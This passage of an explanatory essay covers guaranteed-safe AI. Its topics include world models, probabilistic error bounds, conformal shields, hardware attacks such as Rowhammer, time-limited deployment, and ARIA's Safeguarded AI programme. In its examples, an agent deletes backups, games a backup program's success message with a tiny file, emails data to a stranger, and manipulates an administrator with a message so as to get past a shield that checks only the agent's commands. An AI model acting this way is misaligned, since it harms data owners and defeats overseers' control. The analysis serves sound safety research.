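Suppose the backup turns out to be on the same disk as the live copy, so a disk failure would destroy both. The proof that the agent can protect the data by never deleting the backup is still correct for the modeled database, but that model doesn't match the real one, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the real data is safe.

In the corrected model, the backward search again starts with the state in which neither copy exists. In each of the other three states, a disk failure can follow any action and lead directly to the state with no copies, so the first round adds all three. The safe set is then empty and the specification is unrealizable, which means that no agent, however capable, can guarantee that the data survive.

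PocketOS was in a similar position because its latest backups were on the volume that its agent deleted. If a world model had treated the backups as separate from that volume, a proof based on it would have been valid but would not have protected the data.

The environment's winning strategy, a single disk failure, shows what the problem is. The owner has three options:

- **Change the world.** Putting the backup on a second disk makes the original model true.
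- **Weaken the specification.** If the disk fails in one step out of a thousand, the data survive ten steps with a probability of just over 99%. The owner could accept that limit, but an eleventh step would exceed it.
- **Add an assumption.** If the owner assumes that the disk never fails, the specification becomes realizable again, but the data are no safer than before.

The third option is tempting because the synthesis tool then reports success. An engineer who adds assumptions until a proof succeeds should check that each one is true, not only that it is sufficient for the proof.

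Even if the agent could copy the backup to a second disk itself, the specification would still be unrealizable from the current state, because the first disk may fail during the copy. The owner has to accept the risk of that one step, and the guarantee can begin once the copy is finished.

### Putting a number on model error

Designers can include their doubts about the model in the guarantee. Suppose a policy provably satisfies a specification for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, the policy then satisfies the specification in the real world with probability at least

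(1 − ε)^n

A model that is right in 99.99% of steps (ε = 0.0001) supports only a 37% guarantee over a run of n = 10,000 steps, because 0.9999^10,000 is about 0.37. For a 99% guarantee over the same run, the per-step error rate ε would have to be about one in a million.

The true probability may be much higher than the bound, because many model errors are harmless. But the formula requires the chance of an error to stay below ε in each step *given that the model has been right so far*. If ε is only an average over all runs, the errors in different steps may occur in different runs, and the bound falls to 1 − nε, which is zero in this example.

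The same-disk mistake behaves differently, because it affects either every step or none. If the owner is 95% sure that the backup is on another disk, and the rest of the model is right, the guarantee is 95% whether the agent takes one step or a million. A long run without a disk failure doesn't raise that number, because both possibilities predict the same observations until the disk fails. Running a hundred copies of the database with the same layout doesn't average out the risk either.

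Seshia and colleagues recommend deriving the assumptions together with the controller. Ideally, these are the weakest assumptions that still guarantee the specification, and the system can check them with little computation while it runs and explain them to a human operator. Their early work showed that this is feasible in simple cases. For the database, "the two copies are on different disks" is a good assumption because the agent can query the storage system before each step. "A failure of one disk never damages the other" is worse because ordinary monitoring cannot show that it is false until a disk fails.

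### Harm that the specification omits

An agent that emails the whole database to a stranger satisfies G(live ∨ backup), since the owner still has both copies. The specification is nontrivial and the proof is correct, but neither covers confidentiality, which the owner also cared about.

A designer could try to prohibit harm in general. An appendix to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* sketches a definition that uses a causal model, a set of equations for how some variables determine others. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and the model also contains a default utility that represents what is normal in the situation. An event causes harm if two conditions hold:

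1. The actual outcome is worse than the default.
2. A different event in its place would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose keeping the data has utility 1, losing them has utility 0, and the default utility is 1. Deleting the last copy then causes harm, because waiting would have preserved the data. But if the disk fails in the same step and would have destroyed the copy anyway, the deletion causes no harm by this definition. The definition may be a reasonable way to assign blame afterwards, but the agent has to choose before it knows whether the disk will fail.

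The default matters just as much. If somebody sets it to 0, perhaps because the company never used to keep these data, no outcome is worse than the default, so nothing counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues present the definition as a starting point and admit that it would be challenging to apply in a complex world model.

Simpler measures that stand in for harm have a different weakness. A success message from a backup program usually means that a backup exists, but an agent rewarded for saving storage may find a very small file for which the program also reports success. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people or machines optimise for it. A specification therefore has to be more accurate for a capable agent than for a simple one. It should also have an upper limit, so that the agent can satisfy it completely and has no reason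 to keep optimising.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help by criticising specifications and finding cases where two candidate specifications disagree. This would find many omissions, but not those that all the candidates share, and people would still have to decide which candidate is right.

### When the agent misreads the state

In the database example so far, the agent has known which copies exist. Real agents rely on observations, which they may misread. Conformal shields, proposed in 2025, partly address this problem. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns one uncertain estimate into a set of possible states, and permit an action only if it is safe in every state in that set.

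Suppose the agent may delete an old backup once a newer one is complete, and a neural network judges from the storage logs whether it is. The designer calibrates the network as follows:

1. Collect 999 past backups whose true status is known.
2. Give each one a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the true answer, so that bad mistakes get high scores.
3. For 99% reliability, take the 990th smallest score as the threshold.
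4. For a new backup, put every answer into the set whose score would not exceed the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.9, the set contains every answer to which the network assigns a probability of at least 0.1. When the network assigns a probability of 0.95 to a backup being complete, the set contains only "complete" and the agent may delete the old backup. If that probability is 0.8, the set contains both answers and the shield blocks the deletion.

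The set contains the true answer with probability at least 99%, however bad the network is, as long as the new backup comes from the same kind of situation as the 999 old ones. A bad network produces larger sets, which restrict the agent more but don't make it less safe.

But the 99% is an average over all backups, which is a serious problem when the dangerous case is rare. If only one backup in 200 is incomplete, a network that is always certain of "complete" is right 99.5% of the time. Its sets would meet the 99% target even though the shield would miss every incomplete backup.

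The designer can avoid this by calibrating on incomplete backups separately. For 99% reliability, this takes at least 99 incomplete backups, which the designer could produce by interrupting backups of disposable data. The shield then wrongly treats at most 1% of incomplete backups as complete. If one backup in 200 is incomplete, the risk per deletion is at most one in 20,000, which still adds up over many deletions. The guarantee also assumes that deliberate interruptions look like real ones in the logs.

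For backups, a test restore is better than a statistical guarantee because it shows directly whether the data can be restored. No such test can show whether a car will recognise a pedestrian, so a statistical guarantee may be the best one available.

### Hardware that does not follow the program

A proof about a program assumes that the computer runs it correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. In an attack called Rowhammer, for example, a program accesses some memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. If one of those bits marks a deletion as forbidden, the shield will permit the deletion even though its proof is correct.

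One response is to extend the proofs to hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed in 2023 to build systems from sensors, memory and processors that each come with a physics-based proof and reveal any failure or tampering. Some of these parts would erase their secret keys when opened. This protects secrets, but the erasure is irreversible. If a part holds the only key to the only backup, a false alarm would make that backup permanently unreadable.

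Redundancy is an easier way to reduce the risk of failure. If each of two components fails with probability at most 1/n and the failures are independent, both fail with probability at most 1/n². Suppose two computers run the shield, each has an independent one in 10,000 chance of corruption, and a deletion needs permission from both. The chance that both are corrupt is one in 100 million. Independence is again an assumption about the world, and it doesn't hold for two identical computers with the same flaw.

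### What happens after the guarantee ends

Many guarantees cover only a limited number of steps, because short runs are easier to model and verify. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest deploying an agent for a fixed period. At the end, the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves another period.

A guarantee that covers a limited number of steps can leave the agent in a state where irreversible harm is unavoidable. For example, a guarantee that the data will survive the next two steps allows the agent to start the unstoppable three-step wipe described earlier, which destroys the data just after the guarantee expires. The specification should therefore also require the guaranteed period to end in the safe set, from which a simple backup controller can take over.

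Because stopping is not safe for every system, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires a trustworthy backup that suits the system's use. In the paper's example of an autonomous vehicle, the backup has its own smaller specification and its own world model with weaker assumptions. If the main world model is wrong, the backup's guarantee may still hold.

### People and other agents

The environment includes people, and nobody has an accurate model of them. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and understandable. They propose replacing a precise prediction of what each person will do with a set of possible behaviours, and verifying the policy against all of them.

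This works if the model allows the environment a small enough set of behaviours. Suppose an administrator also has access to the database. If the model lets the administrator do anything, including deleting both copies, the specification is unrealizable again. If it assumes that the administrator never touches the backup, the original guarantee returns. But the agent may be able to influence the administrator. A shield that checks only the agent's own commands would allow a message saying that the backup is obsolete, and that message may lead the administrator to delete it. The assumption therefore has to hold for every message the agent can send, not just for the administrator's usual behaviour. An assumption based on a technical restriction, such as storage that blocks all deletions for 30 days, is much easier to justify.

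People also adapt. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to sharing the road with them. A model of their behaviour that was accurate during a million test miles could become wrong because the cars are so safe. Other AI agents can adapt faster, and a proof that relies on another agent's behaviour, as in the two-server example, no longer applies if that behaviour changes.

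### The dispute over feasibility

Critics and supporters of these methods disagree mainly about how often anyone can close the gaps. Seshia and colleagues doubted that full synthesis would be possible for many AI systems. They noted in 2017 that engineers had theories for combining digital circuits into larger designs, but none for systems that mix learned and ordinary components.

Seshia also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and the two positions are compatible. The later framework accepts any AI system, whether or not its policy was synthesised, if a verifier can establish that the system or its output satisfies the specification. This avoids the doubt about synthesis but does not refute it, and the problem of modelling the environment remains.

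The more fundamental objection is that proofs establish facts about symbols, not about the physical world. Critics argue that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which to derive how a machine will affect the world, and that the rules for society are even less complete. They add that even with complete rules, nobody could measure the initial conditions precisely enough to predict those effects.

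One argument is that a model needs to be sound but not precise. It doesn't have to predict a machine's exact temperature if it includes a correct upper limit of 50 degrees. This argument is convincing for quantities with known limits, and engineers have long worked this way. But it doesn't help with a variable that nobody thought to include, such as the location of a backup. And if the designer widens the model to cover every possibility, the specification may become unrealizable.

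Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can carry out a complicated and dangerous plan only if the world is predictable enough to plan in, so if such AIs are possible, sufficiently accurate world models should be too. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the AI needs to predict only one course of events that works, while a safety proof has to cover every possible one. The AI's world model could also consist of billions of network weights that no person can audit.

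Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and in a world model those assumptions are at least written down. A regulator can dispute "the backup is on another disk" but not an assumption that is implicit in training data. This is a good reason to write world models, but it doesn't show that a proof about the model is worth more than other evidence, since tests in the real environment can reveal mistakes in the model that carry over to the proof. If the backup is actually on the same disk as the database, an engineer who unplugs that disk in a test will find out within minutes.

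*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes two safeguards for DNA synthesis. One is machines that cannot synthesise certain pathogens, and the other is an agent that verifies that any given sequence has a sufficiently low risk of harmful use. Critics say that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body, which is far beyond current science. Supporters reply that they only want machines that provably refuse to make certain sequences, which requires a list of those sequences and a secure computer. The critics are right about the agent, but their argument hardly affects the machines.

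Critics also object that supporters justify the research by the dangers of general-purpose AI, but cite narrow systems such as power grids when they discuss feasibility. Some supporters concede that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots. This matters because an agent can cause irreversible harm by manipulating people through text, without making any forbidden tool calls.

The guarantee holds only if the world model is right, so supporters also plan to monitor the deployed system for signs that the model is wrong. Some critics say that a real guarantee would make this monitoring pointless, but they overlook that condition, which shows how easily the word "guaranteed" misleads people.

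Recent progress supports the supporters' view that AI can reduce the work of producing proofs. In 2024, verifying even simple software took a great deal of expert work, and Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would take over most of it. They suggested training a system only on mathematics and computer science, so that it would know too little about the world to be dangerous. The VeriContest results show that general-purpose language models can now do much of the verification work. But no proof checker can confirm that a description of a storage system, a city or a human body leaves out nothing important.

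### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest attempt described here to put these ideas into practice. The original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an autonomous AI act only within a specification. Advanced AI would help experts write the world model, search for proofs and train a controller that a verifier can check. The programme had three parts: languages and tools, machine learning, and applications.

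Dalrymple promised a proof of concept in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain, with AI that was more effective and more robust than existing operations. He also hoped to influence international politics. If researchers agreed that guaranteed systems could make advanced AI safe within 15 years, and earn more than 5% of what unrestricted AI would earn in the meantime, countries and companies might find it rational to cooperate on this approach.

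ARIA later abandoned much of this plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that the last four or five leading models had all exceeded his expectations. He concluded that a dedicated team was no longer worth funding, because ordinary commercial models would soon have most of the necessary abilities. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part shortly before applications closed and moved that part's £18 million to the tools.

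ARIA next changed its target applications. It had originally aimed to demonstrate a much safer way of offering powerful AI than a general chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk models openly available. ARIA therefore dropped a planned funding round for physical systems such as power grids and chose cybersecurity as the main application.

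Version 2.0 of the plan appeared in May 2026 under a new director, Nora Ammann. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, gives two reasons for the changes:

| | 2024 plan | Version 2.0 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | Fund specialised machine learning | Build tools for existing AI agents | AI advanced faster than expected |
| Wider aim | International consensus on gatekeepers | Make society more resilient | Timely consensus became less likely |

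The new plan is more realistic, but it gives up restricting the AI itself, which is where guarantees would have mattered most for advanced AI. A verified firewall protects a water company from attacks by any AI, including one that no gatekeeper controls, but it doesn't limit the AI in any other way. Ammann also acknowledges that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to audit. One part of the programme develops ways to show these auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

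The programme has so far produced mostly useful groundwork, and ARIA's account of this work includes no finished system that operates under a quantitative guarantee. ARIA funded 22 theory projects to define common languages for world models, specifications, controllers and certificates. Kosoy, whose work on learning with an advisor was discussed earlier, leads one of them. A team working on drug supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models and is now developing products with companies. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

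Its best precedent is HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Ammann reports that its verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. This is strong evidence for proofs about software, but not for proofs about how an aircraft flies. ARIA (2026) describes the benefit as "mathematical proof that a system's behaviour is confined to its specification", which is true only if the hardware works correctly and the other assumptions hold.

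ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, with targets ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In its funding call, ARIA asks for machine-checked proofs with clearly stated assumptions, and a separate team will attack each verified system. If the proof checker is sound, any successful attack must exploit a false assumption, an omission from the specification or something outside the verified component. The attacks should therefore show which of these weaknesses matter most in practice.
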